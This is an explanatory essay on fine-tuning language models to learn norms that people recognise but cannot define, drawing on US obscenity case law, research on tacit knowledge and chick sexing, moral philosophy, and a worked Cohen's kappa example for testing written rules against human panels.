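# Fine-tuning a model on norms that people recognise but cannot define

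## Obscenity as the standard example, and how fine-tuning works

People can apply some norms to individual cases but cannot write down a rule that would give the same verdicts. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a fairly small set of examples, offers a way to teach a model such a norm without defining it first. Obscenity in American law is the usual example of a norm that is hard to define. Judges had good reason to define it, since a conviction could mean prison, and they spent decades trying.

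The best-known sentence in that history comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). Nico Jacobellis managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, which first showed Louis Malle's French film *Les Amants* (*The Lovers*) on 13 November 1959. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, local officers raided the cinema after a complaint, confiscated the film and arrested him. Three Ohio judges convicted him on two counts and fined him a total of $2,500. The film is about a woman, bored with her marriage, who leaves her husband and family for a young archaeologist. The state's objection was based almost entirely on one explicit love scene in the last reel. Cinemas in about 100 larger American cities had shown the film, and at least two nationally known critics had ranked it among the best of its year.

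Six of the nine justices voted to reverse the conviction, but no opinion had the support of more than two of them. William Brennan, joined by Arthur Goldberg, applied the Court's existing test and found the film not obscene. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the Constitution forbade such a conviction for any film. Byron White agreed with the result and gave no reasons. Potter Stewart, writing alone, concluded in one paragraph that the Constitution limited criminal law in this area to "hard-core pornography". He declined to define that phrase further and wrote that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so ...". He said that this film was not hard-core pornography.

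Stewart's words therefore concerned hard-core pornography, which he took to be a narrow class, though people often quote them as a test of obscenity in general. Chief Justice Earl Warren, dissenting, doubted that anyone could define "hard-core pornography" more clearly than "obscenity". John Marshall Harlan, who also dissented, conceded that the matter depends in the end on how material "happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges". Stewart still relied on recognition, but he expected it to be surer for this narrower class.

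Stewart came closer to a definition two years later, in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ginzburg v. United States*. He called hard-core pornography "a distinct and easily identifiable class of material" and, to prevent misunderstanding, quoted a description from a government brief. It covers photographs and films of sexual acts "with no pretense of artistic value", crude comic strips, and booklets that make no attempt to portray character or situation. Much of this is a plain list, but applying it requires already knowing what a pretence of artistic value looks like. Stewart also found most of Ginzburg's publications vulgar and unedifying but still placed them outside the class, so by his own account he was recognising something other than what he disliked.

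According to a footnote in the same dissent, government counsel had told the justices that the vast majority of prosecutions under the federal statute involved hard-core material, and that these usually ended in guilty pleas and never reached the Court. People plead guilty for many reasons, but the remark suggests that the famous cases are a skewed sample, made up of those that someone thought worth fighting over.

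### From Hicklin to Miller

Courts had been trying to define obscenity for about a century. In *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), English judges asked whether material tended to deprave and corrupt people open to such influences, which made the most impressionable reader the standard for everyone. In 1913 the American judge Learned Hand doubted that society would forbid whatever "might corrupt the most corruptible", in a passage that the U.S. Supreme Court revisited in *Jacobellis*. He suggested that "obscene" should mark "the present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame", and he accepted that this point would shift over time.

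*Roth v. United States* (1957) replaced the susceptible person with the average person in the test for obscenity. A jury had to ask whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the dominant theme of the whole work appealed to "prurient interest", which California's statute defined as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion. The justices reasoned that obscenity deserved no constitutional protection because it was utterly without redeeming social importance. They did not settle which community's standards applied. In *Jacobellis*, Brennan took the community to be the nation, while Warren thought that nobody could prove a national standard.

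In *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), a case about the eighteenth-century novel known as *Fanny Hill*, three U.S. Supreme Court justices split the test into separate elements and required all of them: prurient appeal, patent offensiveness by community standards, and an utter lack of redeeming social value. The Court in *Roth* had presumed that obscene material was worthless, but prosecutors now had to prove it, a burden that Chief Justice Warren Burger later described as virtually impossible to meet.

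No test for obscenity had the support of a majority of the justices. From 1967 they reversed a conviction whenever at least five of them, each applying his own test, found the material protected, and they decided 31 cases this way. Some of them had to watch the exhibits. *The Brethren* (1979), by Bob Woodward and Scott Armstrong, describes the screenings in a passage excerpted on UMKC's law-school teaching page *Regulation of Obscenity*. Several justices and most of their clerks sat on folding chairs in a basement storeroom or a conference room, and clerks called out Stewart's line in the dark.

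The justices tried to end this practice in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). The defendant had sent five unsolicited brochures, mostly explicit pictures advertising sex books and a film, to a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. Five justices agreed on a test, the first majority for one since *Roth*. A state may treat a work as obscene only if all of the following hold:

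- the average person, by contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest;
- the work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines;
- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Each part of this test requires someone to make a judgment. For "community standards", jurors draw on what they know of the people around them. Burger, who wrote for the majority, thought the country too big and too diverse for a single formulation, and saw no reason why Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what Las Vegas tolerated. The requirement that state law define the conduct comes nearest to a rule, because a legislature can list acts. But Burger's examples of what a statute might list each begin with "Patently offensive representations or descriptions",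 so jurors who know which acts to look for must still decide whether the depiction is patently offensive. For "serious value", Burger gave an easy case on each side. Medical textbooks need graphic anatomical illustrations, and a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf does not redeem an otherwise obscene book. He gave no comparable examples for the works in between.

The majority accepted that different juries might reach different conclusions about the same material. Appellate judges could also overrule a jury based on their own judgement. The justices did so the next year, as UMKC recounts, when they unanimously reversed a Georgia conviction for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge*.

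Brennan had written the leading opinions in *Roth*, *Jacobellis* and *Memoirs*, but by 1973 he had given up on defining obscenity and held that no formulation could adequately separate it from protected expression. Burger replied for the U.S. Supreme Court majority that the law needs terms that give people fair warning, not "god-like precision", and that hard cases at the margin do not make a term useless. This is reasonable for criminal law, since most dealers in such material live among the people they might offend and can guess what a jury will make of it. But the warning works only for someone who already has the community's sense of what is offensive, because no one could learn that sense from the statute.

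### Recognition-based norms and explicit rules

A recognition-based norm is one that people apply by judging cases on sight, without being able to state a rule that gives the same verdicts. An explicit rule is a written statement that someone who lacks the norm could apply and still reach the intended verdicts. Suppose an intelligent visitor from a society with no shame about sex had to apply *Miller*. The visitor could check whether a brochure shows one of the acts that the statute lists, but could not tell whether it is "patently offensive". By these definitions, *Miller* is a recognition-based norm that contains part of an explicit rule.

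A norm that people recognise but cannot define may still be public, and people who share it may agree quickly on most cases. A definition may be possible even though the people who apply the norm cannot supply one. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about why they cannot.

Tact is a familiar example. When a woman recovering from an illness asks whether she looks tired, an answer that is kind from her sister may be wounding from her manager. A joke told at a funeral can be in bad taste when a guest tells it but a relief to everyone when the widow does. Prose can also sound false. A letter of condolence may contain every proper sentiment and leave its reader sure that the writer felt none of them. The reader often cannot identify the offending word, or picks one that would go unnoticed in another letter.

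A clerk who knew no English could enforce a list of banned words by comparing letters, and so could a few lines of code, because the norm is nothing more than the list. But anyone who used the same list to judge obscenity would pass a crude scene written in chaste vocabulary and reject a medical textbook. In *Jacobellis*, Warren gave the harder case of a technical treatise on pornography, which may be inoffensive in most circumstances but obscene when someone sells it to children. The treatise contains the same words in both cases, so no list of words can distinguish them.

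### What fine-tuning changes in a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. To write, the program picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and calculates again. The results depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Developers first set the weights by running the program over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them slightly, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. After this the model can continue a letter of condolence or a dirty joke, since its training text held plenty of both, but nothing so far has steered it towards good letters or jokes rather than bad ones.

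Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples that people have chosen or judged for a purpose. It makes many changes to the model's weights, most of them small. It does not add a list of rules or an entry for "tact" that someone could read, so developers normally learn what the changes do by looking at what the model writes.

Unlike fine-tuning, a written instruction changes the model's input but not its weights. If a user types "be tactful" before a request, the result depends on what the model learned about the word "tactful" in earlier training. Fine-tuning is attractive for norms that people recognise but cannot define because it needs only examples, whereas an instruction has to put the norm into words. Stewart could not have written an instruction of much use to anyone else, but he could have sorted a thousand films by whether they were obscene.

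One kind of case is a demonstration, an example of the wanted output that the model is trained to imitate. To teach tact this way, somebody writes or picks out a good answer to the tired woman's question, and training makes that answer more probable word by word. The wanted output can also be a verdict. A developer might pair descriptions of films with the words "obscene" or "not obscene", and the model would learn to classify films rather than to write inoffensively.

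In a preference comparison, a person judges which of two outputs is better without stating a reason. For example, someone reads two answers to the tired woman and marks the more tactful one. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Some methods do this using a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to score outputs.

Comparisons suit a norm that people can only recognise, because the judge has to choose the better answer but not write one. Many people who can spot a tactless letter could not write a tactful one. A comparison also shows a worse answer beside the better one, whereas a set of demonstrations may contain only successes, with no sign of which features made them succeed. But a comparison does not record the judge's reasons. If the kinder answer was also shorter, the choice alone does not show whether the judge preferred it for its kindness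 or its brevity.

Comparisons also don't show where a boundary lies. When two answers are both cruel, one is usually less so, and a judge who marks it as better hasn't indicated where cruelty begins. Stewart, by contrast, had to decide whether a single film was obscene. A developer who wants a model to respect such a boundary, and not just to prefer the better of two answers, also needs judgements on single cases.

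Anyone who fine-tunes a model on such a norm has to answer three questions. Is the norm really impossible to define, or has nobody yet tried hard enough to write a rule, which would be easier to apply and inspect? If no rule will work, can a model learn the norm itself from examples, rather than something that merely correlates with it in them? And how could anyone check that the model has learned the norm, without a definition to compare it against?

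## Why people can recognise a norm they cannot define

Whether a norm is really impossible to define depends on why the people who apply it have failed to define it. There are at least four possible reasons. They may follow a simple rule without being able to report it. They may weigh many features at once, with each feature's weight depending on the others. New cases may keep arising that nobody foresaw when wording a definition. Or the standard may be whatever a particular community accepts, in which case it changes when the community does. More than one of these can hold for the same norm. A developer who suspects a hidden simple rule has good reason to look for it, but would waste the effort on a standard that will have changed in ten years.

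### Simple rules that people follow without knowing it

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe what causes their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the pair they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

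Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who only heard about a situation tended to explain a judgement in the same way as the people who had made it. They concluded that people often explain their judgements with a plausible theory of why anyone would make them. Other psychologists thought this too sweeping. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people report fairly well on what they attend to while they work, and go wrong mainly when they answer afterwards about things they never attended to.

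None of the shoppers would have accepted "further right is better" as a standard of quality. The hidden rule behind people's judgments may therefore be a bias they would reject, and a model trained on those judgments would learn it too.

Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who popularised the phrase "tacit knowledge", drew on a similar experiment. *The Tacit Dimensions of Normative Rules* (Allen, 2019) describes how people who received electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables learned to brace themselves, without knowing that they were doing so or which syllables made them do it. The experimenters could have stated the rule, because they had chosen the syllables.

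Chick sexing is a more useful case, because experts at it have a real skill. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but obvious signs of sex such as the comb appear only after about a month. Professional sexers can tell within hours of hatching, and *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how. *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, from The Last Word on Nothing, quotes Horsey's paper for a remark one sexer had heard from a colleague: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

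Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found a rule that accounts for much of an expert's skill at sexing chicks. They watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered on 18 pictures of chicks' genitals. He circled a swelling the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. The psychologists then compared the circled areas and saw that the bead bulged outwards in males but was flat or concave in females. When they sketched the contrast for Carlson, he agreed that it distinguished males from females.

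To test the rule, the researchers showed the pictures, nine of each sex, to students and academics with no experience of chicks. The pictures came from a 1941 paper on rare and difficult types, so they were harder to sort than a typical batch of chicks. Everyone first guessed without help. One of two groups then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and described the male bead as round, like a ball or watermelon, and the female bead as flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Both groups then sorted the pictures again in a new order, without being told how they had done the first time. Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years' experience, also sorted them.

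| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% correct | 84% correct |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% correct | 54.1% correct |
| Professional sexers | 72% correct | (one attempt only) |

The novices also began to make the experts' mistakes. The picture-by-picture correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before they read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards. This was higher than the correlation between two random halves of the professional group (0.57), though that last figure can't mean much with only five professionals.

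The study was small, and the instructed novices were all at one university and the uninstructed ones at another. A person also could not become a sexer in a minute. Professionals exceed 98 per cent on live birds, partly because they can squeeze the bead and watch it change shape. They told Biederman and Shiffrar that they had reached 95 per cent within a few months but had needed two to six years to reach their best, and they spent much of that time on very rare types in which the bulge is hard to see. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers recognise these types by matching them to remembered birds. A short rule seems to cover most chicks, with memory for particular cases covering the rest.

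The chick sexers could partly describe their method. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none recalled seeing a simple diagram during training. They had sorted live birds while an expert checked the results, so they learned from verdicts, much as a model does in fine-tuning. This took them months, though they could have learned the same thing from a drawing.

One large difference between chicks and jokes or letters of condolence is that a chick has a sex whatever the sexers think. When sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked. Biederman and Shiffrar could therefore check their rule against the facts, but there is no comparable physical test for whether a joke is tactless.

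### Features whose weight depends on the rest

People use the word "game" without difficulty, but anyone who looks for one feature common to all games will fail. The word is Ludwig Wittgenstein's standard example of one that resists a simple rule. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) explains the idea with four imaginary games. The first and second share one feature, the second and third share another, and the third and fourth share yet another, but no feature is common to all four. Wittgenstein called such overlapping likenesses family resemblances.

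In tact and humour, the same feature can also count in opposite directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls this holism about reasons and gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is often a reason to make the remark, but it may be no reason at all if the remark would also offend. It counts for more when the mood is too sombre, and it may count only because the audience is ready to appreciate it. A list that gave each feature a fixed score would get many of these cases wrong.

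Holism does not rule out a definition. The conditions under which humour counts might be finite and orderly, in which case a patient person could write them all down. Philosophers who believe in moral principles have made this point against holists, and it seems right. But the definition would have to cover how features combine, so it could be far too long for anyone to remember.

Even people who weigh the features correctly may be unable to name them. According to Allen, Polanyi thought this was because we attend *from* some things *to* others. A blind man with a stick uses the pressure on his palm as a clue to what lies in front of him, but he notices the object rather than the pressure. Similarly, we know a familiar face by its features, but usually fail to recognise those features one at a time in a cut-up photograph. A psychiatrist who could tell genuine epileptic seizures from hysterical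 ones could not name the signs he relied on, so his students had to learn by watching him diagnose. People who turn their attention to the details tend to stop perceiving the whole, which makes the details hard to report.

Polanyi also worked out that cyclists stay upright roughly by steering towards the side on which they are falling, and remarked that no cyclist could ride by applying this rule. This differs from recognising a face because the rule is short and correct, and an engineer could build it into a machine, but a cyclist has no time to use it. So people's inability to work from a rule is weak evidence that no rule exists.

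### Cases that no wording foresaw

H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they settle the plain cases and leave others undecided. If a town bans vehicles from its park, the ban plainly covers a car, but it is not obvious whether it covers a child's electric toy car.

Hart blamed two handicaps that affect anyone who tries to regulate the future. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares how lawyers guide judges with how developers guide AI models, quotes them as "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who wrote the ban did not think of toy cars, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's pleasure. Hart thought that a court faced with such a case has to balance the competing interests.

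The unsettled aim is the more serious obstacle for anyone learning from examples. A person who weighs familiar features without being able to list them can still give a verdict. With the toy car, there may be no verdict until somebody chooses one, and a learner could not infer it from a thousand earlier decisions about lorries and motorcycles.

Writing more rules doesn't fully define a norm. Allen points out that someone must judge whether each rule applies to a given case, and that a further rule about when to apply it would need the same kind of judgement. No set of rules can provide for events that nobody has imagined.

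### Standards that belong to a community

American obscenity law makes this part of its test, since jurors must apply the standards of their own community under *Miller*. Tsu describes an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see an act of filial piety, Tsu writes, while a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not understand why anyone calls them pious. The foreigner has yet to learn how Chinese people look at the duties of children.

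The sociologist Harry Collins calls this sort of knowledge collective tacit knowledge, because people can acquire it only by taking part in a society. Someone could still define filial piety by recording how people use the term, as a lexicographer does, but the definition would fit only one community at one time. Its author would have to keep asking the members what they now think, and so would rely mostly on their judgement.

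### McDowell's argument that no code captures ethical judgement

In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) argues that ethical competence cannot be codified. He begins with kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kind behaviour, an ability McDowell compares to perception. This ability involves more than gentleness towards other people's feelings. Sometimes an action will upset one person but another person has a right to it, and a kind person has to see that the right matters more. So judging well about kindness requires a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, a sense of everything else that might matter in a situation.

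McDowell thinks it is implausible, for any adult moral outlook, that this knowledge consists of principles which together with the facts imply what to do. He agrees with Aristotle that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle the author of a moral code, she would meet cases in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind since writing it.

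An opponent may answer that such a person could not judge consistently unless she were following some principle, even if she can't state it. McDowell replies with an example of Wittgenstein's. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. He then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Nothing he wrote or said earlier ruled this out. Even saying "I'm adding 2 each time" would not have done so, because he may have understood those words in his own way too.

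McDowell does not think this should worry teachers. We are right to be confident that pupils will go on as we do, but in his view that confidence rests on reactions that people share, not on a mechanism that a grasp of the rule has set up in the pupil's mind. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who lists among these reactions a shared sense of humour, of what is outrageous, and "of what is similar to what else". If even arithmetic depends on such agreement, then ethical judgements can be consistent without a formula.

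A child learning to be kind sees what to do in a few cases and hears some talk about why. If learning meant finding a hidden formula, the child would have to guess it from very little evidence, which McDowell finds harder to believe than the learning it was meant to explain. He suggests instead that the child already shares human nature and a way of life with the teacher, and that a few examples are enough to sharpen a sensitivity that rests on both.

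The example of the pupil removes one reason for thinking that ethics must have a code, but it can't establish that ethics has none, since "add 2" is a good rule for producing even numbers. McDowell's claim that moral outlooks resist codification relies mainly on how implausible the alternative looks to "an unprejudiced eye". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, if the argument about rules succeeds, it applies wherever people use concepts or reason at all. It would then not show anything distinctive about morality.

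### The argument that there must be a pattern

McDowell's work influenced the moral particularists, philosophers who deny that morality is best understood in terms of principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) tried to refute them in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They start from the way our moral judgements change as we learn facts that can be stated without moral vocabulary. We learn that someone broke a promise and think the action wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide that it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and think it wrong again.

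Their main argument, as Tsu reports it, runs as follows:

1. People learn a word such as "right" or "game" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it to new cases, or recognise that a new case is unclear.
3. They could not do this unless the cases had something in common that they had picked up.
4. That common element must lie in the non-evaluative facts, because moral words apply to things on account of how those things are.

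It follows that right actions form a pattern in the non-evaluative facts, even if the pattern is enormously complex and nobody can put it into words. The pattern need not be a single shared feature. In Tsu's example, each of the four games has at least one of three features, and having at least one of them would count as a pattern. Family resemblance therefore doesn't undermine the argument.

McDowell can agree that people learn from a few examples and go on to new cases, since this is part of his own account of teaching, but he explains it differently. In his view, right actions may belong together only because people who share a form of life respond to them alike, and it may be impossible to pick out the group without using the moral word. Tsu notes that this claim is modest, because McDowell says only that there *need* be no pattern in the facts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, by contrast,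 have to show that there must be one.

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts some version of the claim that moral words apply because of how things are. If two actions are alike in every other respect, one can't be right and the other wrong. It follows that someone with unlimited time could list every possible situation with its correct verdict. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides agree that such a list would not be a principle. It would be extremely long and full of irrelevant detail, and it would explain nothing.

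Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue against McDowell that if right actions had nothing in common at the level of plain fact, it would be incredible that we all call the same ones right. Tsu replies that people have no trouble calling both jadeite and nephrite jade, even though the two minerals have different structures and compositions.

He also collects other explanations of how people learn a word without finding a common element. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests they learn what typical birds are like. The philosopher John Horty thinks they learn defaults with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins".

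These are good objections to the idea that everything a word covers shares a single feature, but much weaker objections to the idea that someone could learn the word from plain facts. How closely a bird resembles a robin is a plain fact about the bird, and so is whether it falls under a default or one of the exceptions. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a poor definition of "jade" by philosophical standards, and Tsu dismisses it as trivial, but a novice with the right instruments could use it to sort stones.

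Tsu raises a more troublesome objection, which comes from the philosopher Jay Garfield. The objection is that creatures with limited minds can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, and nobody has produced such a pattern for words like "game". In 2000 it was reasonable to ask how anyone could learn a regularity too complicated to state. Language models have since made this less mysterious, because they learn from examples to write grammatical and mostly sensible English, and no one can write out what they have learned as a set of rules, though people may learn such regularities differently.

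Philosophers had brought neural networks into this dispute much earlier. Jonathan Dancy, one of the most radical particularists, suggested that such networks might help to explain how people classify situations without principles. Marcello Guarini trained simple networks to classify moral cases and used them in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) to cast doubt on Dancy's suggestion. Even if a program learns from cases and has no principle written into it, a principle may still describe what it learned.

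### A learner that sees only verdicts

If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a learner with enough verdicts and a full enough description of each case could in principle find the pattern without sharing any human reactions. The visitor from a society with no shame about sex could learn what "patently offensive" means by studying decided cases. But their argument doesn't limit how many cases the visitor would need, and an extremely complex pattern might require more than all the courts in America have decided.

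If McDowell is right, the visitor is in a worse position than a local child, because the child and the teacher already see the same things as similar. The visitor might agree with the locals on every past case for his own reasons and then disagree on the next, like the pupil who went on from 1000 to 1004. His past agreement is therefore weaker evidence that he will keep agreeing than the child's would be.

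The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims that particularists might be making. The weaker is that the *meaning* of a moral word includes no description in plain factual terms. Someone who knew which actions the word applied to might still discover what unites them, so training on verdicts could succeed. The stronger claim is that there is nothing to discover, so a learner could memorise verdicts but would have no basis for extending them to new cases. According to the encyclopedia, theorising about moral concepts and words is unlikely to settle which claim is true. If a learner that saw only plain factual descriptions predicted new verdicts well, that would be evidence against the stronger claim, at least for the kinds of case tested.

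A language model differs somewhat from the visitor, however, because before fine-tuning it has already been trained on a lot of text by people who were amused, insulted or comforted by one another. That training may have given it much of the sense of similarity that McDowell thinks a pupil needs. If so, a few hundred verdicts might teach it a norm, as a few examples teach a child. It is uncertain how far text can substitute for a shared life, since Cavell's list includes feelings as well as ways of speaking, and text records feelings only when someone writes them down.

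### Moral dumbfounding

Experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt cast doubt on the assumption made so far, that people's verdicts respond to something in the case. Participants held on to a verdict after giving up every reason they had offered for it. The best-known story they were given, from a 2000 study with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

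Most of the students who heard the story thought the siblings had done wrong. Some mentioned the risks of inbreeding or emotional damage, and the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded both. Many then said they could not explain why it was wrong but simply knew that it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason mostly afterwards, to defend them.

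Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this reading in 2015. They found that many participants did not believe the story's assurance that sex between the siblings would cause no harm, so these participants had a reason to condemn it. Others thought that incest is wrong in itself, which is also a reason. After excluding both groups, the researchers found hardly anyone who seemed dumbfounded.

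Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people who agree with a reason suggested by a researcher may not have based their judgement on it. They asked participants to give their reasons unprompted, and checked whether participants applied the harm reason to other situations. Few participants passed every test, and dumbfounding reappeared.

The participants may have had a rule that they defended badly when challenged, or they may have had no rule. Either way, Royzman and colleagues' finding is a problem for anyone collecting verdicts to train on. If participants silently added a risk of harm to the story, they judged a different story from the written one. A model trained on the written story and their verdicts would learn that harmless incest is wrong, even though some participants had condemned only harmful incest.

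### What each cause predicts about learning from examples

If a norm comes down to a simple hidden rule, a model should learn it quickly, provided the examples vary enough to separate the rule from features that happen to accompany it. Mistakes should cluster on rare types in which the key feature is hard to see, as they did in chick sexing. Training on verdicts would work but would usually be unnecessary, because a developer who found the rule could just write it down. A model might also match the judges very closely by copying their preference for whatever is on the right.

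When many features interact, a learner should need far more examples, and should improve gradually as it sees more combinations. It should learn typical cases before unusual ones, such as robins before penguins when learning what a bird is. It should make most of its mistakes on unfamiliar combinations of familiar features. If every funeral joke in the training examples came from a guest and was in bad taste, the learner will probably reject the widow's joke too, even if it has seen many examples of widows and of jokes. Adding examples of widows joking at funerals should help.

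If a norm has open texture, a learner should do well on cases that resemble its training examples, but may not do well on new kinds of case. More examples of the old kinds will not help with the toy car if nobody has decided how much quiet the town would give up. The learner will still produce a verdict, perhaps with no sign of doubt. People who share the norm are likely to hesitate or disagree over such a case, and somebody has to decide it before there is anything to learn.

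When a standard belongs to a community, a model trained on that community's verdicts should agree with its members more than with people elsewhere, and should agree with them less as the years pass. If the training examples mix verdicts from Maine and Las Vegas without labelling them by place, the model may learn a compromise that neither place accepts. A brochure that offended jurors in 1973 might not offend their grandchildren, but a model trained only on verdicts from 1973 would still label it obscene. Testing the model on old verdicts would not reveal that the standard had changed.

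## Testing whether a written rule would be enough

A developer seldom knows in advance why people cannot define a norm, but can test fairly easily whether a particular rule would be enough. Someone first writes the best rule they can. People who have only the rule then judge a set of new cases, and the developer compares their judgments with those of a panel, a group of people who share the norm and judge the same cases by recognition.

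The test cases have to be new to the rule's writer, who could otherwise fit the wording to them. Finding people who have only the rule to go on is harder. An American adult given a written rule about obscenity will use her own sense of the obscene wherever the rule is vague, which makes the rule look better than it is. For a publisher's house style, anyone outside the firm can serve as a tester, but for obscenity the developer may have to find testers abroad. A language model is a poor substitute because its training text included plenty of material that people call obscene, along with their complaints about it.

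The developer also needs a second panel from the same community to judge the same cases by recognition, without seeing the first panel's verdicts. People who share a norm still disagree about some cases, so outsiders applying the written rule should not be expected to match the first panel more closely than the second panel does.

### A worked example with Cohen's kappa

Suppose the developer collects 100 passages from novels, magazines and websites. The first panel calls 32 of them obscene. The second panel and the rule-followers each call 32 obscene too, but not quite the same passages.

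| | Second panel | Rule-followers |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene according to both them and the first panel | 26 | 20 |
| Obscene according to the first panel only | 6 | 12 |
| Obscene according to them only | 6 | 12 |
| Obscene according to neither | 62 | 56 |
| **Agreement with the first panel** | **88** | **76** |

Much of the agreement on 76 passages out of 100 would happen by chance. If two judges each called 32 per cent of passages obscene at random, they would both say "obscene" for 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.1024 of the passages and both say "not obscene" for 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.4624. They would therefore agree on 0.5648 of the passages, or about 56 in 100.

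Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

- Second panel: (0.88 − 0.5648) / (1 − 0.5648) = 0.3152 / 0.4352 ≈ 0.72
- Rule-followers: (0.76 − 0.5648) / (1 − 0.5648) = 0.1952 / 0.4352 ≈ 0.45

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The second panel scored 0.72 rather than 1 because people who share the norm disagree about some passages, with or without a written rule. What the rule misses is therefore measured by the gap between 0.72 and the rule-followers' 0.45. The rule-followers passed 12 passages that the first panel rejected and rejected 12 that the first panel passed, so making the rule stricter or laxer would mostly replace one kind of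 mistake with the other.

The correction matters most when violations are rare. If only 5 of the 100 passages were obscene, a judge who never called anything obscene would agree with the panel on 95 of them but have a kappa of 0. Kappa also changes with the mix of cases, so the developer should compare the two figures only when both come from the same passages.

With only a hundred passages, the rough 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly, running from 0.58 to 0.87 for the second panel and from 0.26 to 0.64 for the rule-followers. With 400 passages and the same rates of agreement, the intervals would be half as wide and no longer overlap.

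The gap could mean that the rule is vague or that it is wrong. To find out which, the developer can have several people apply the rule separately. If they disagree with one another, the wording is too vague. If they agree with one another but not with the panel, the rule is clear but describes a different norm.

A large gap is also evidence only against the rule that was tested. Chick sexers worked for decades without a diagram that two psychologists later drew from 18 pictures. The developer should study the 24 disputed passages, have the rule rewritten, preferably by somebody new, and test it again on passages that nobody involved has seen. If the gap remains after several attempts by different writers, it is reasonable to believe that no rule of usable length will close it. Some writers will close it by adding an exception for every passage that went wrong, but this turns the rule into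 a list of decided cases.

### Rules compared with decided cases

Decided cases can convey a norm, much as precedents guide a judge. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared this approach with written rules. In one task, people decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the right answer was what the moderators had done. In the other, people rated social media posts for toxicity from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the average rating given by earlier raters with a similar experience of online abuse.

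Some participants worked from the community's published rules or from the guidelines for rating toxicity. Others saw the 15 past cases that a program had picked as closest in meaning to the new case. They marked which were real precedents, and the new case received the verdict that most of the marked cases had received.

In four of the five groups tested, people's verdicts were more accurate when based on cases than on rules, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. Chen and Zhang also gave the task to a version of GPT-4, which was 20.8 to 32.9 points more accurate with cases in those four groups. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask strangers to judge their quarrels, neither people nor GPT-4 did significantly better with cases, perhaps because the moderators tended to leave doubtful comments up.

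After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own verdict, which did not have to follow them. In the four groups where cases had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had read the rules. Participants could evidently tell which past cases resembled the new one, but lost most of the benefit when they judged for themselves. Merely seeing the cases did not help much, which counts slightly against the idea that people learn a norm by looking at examples. In r/AmItheAsshole, though, the free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those of people who had read the rules.

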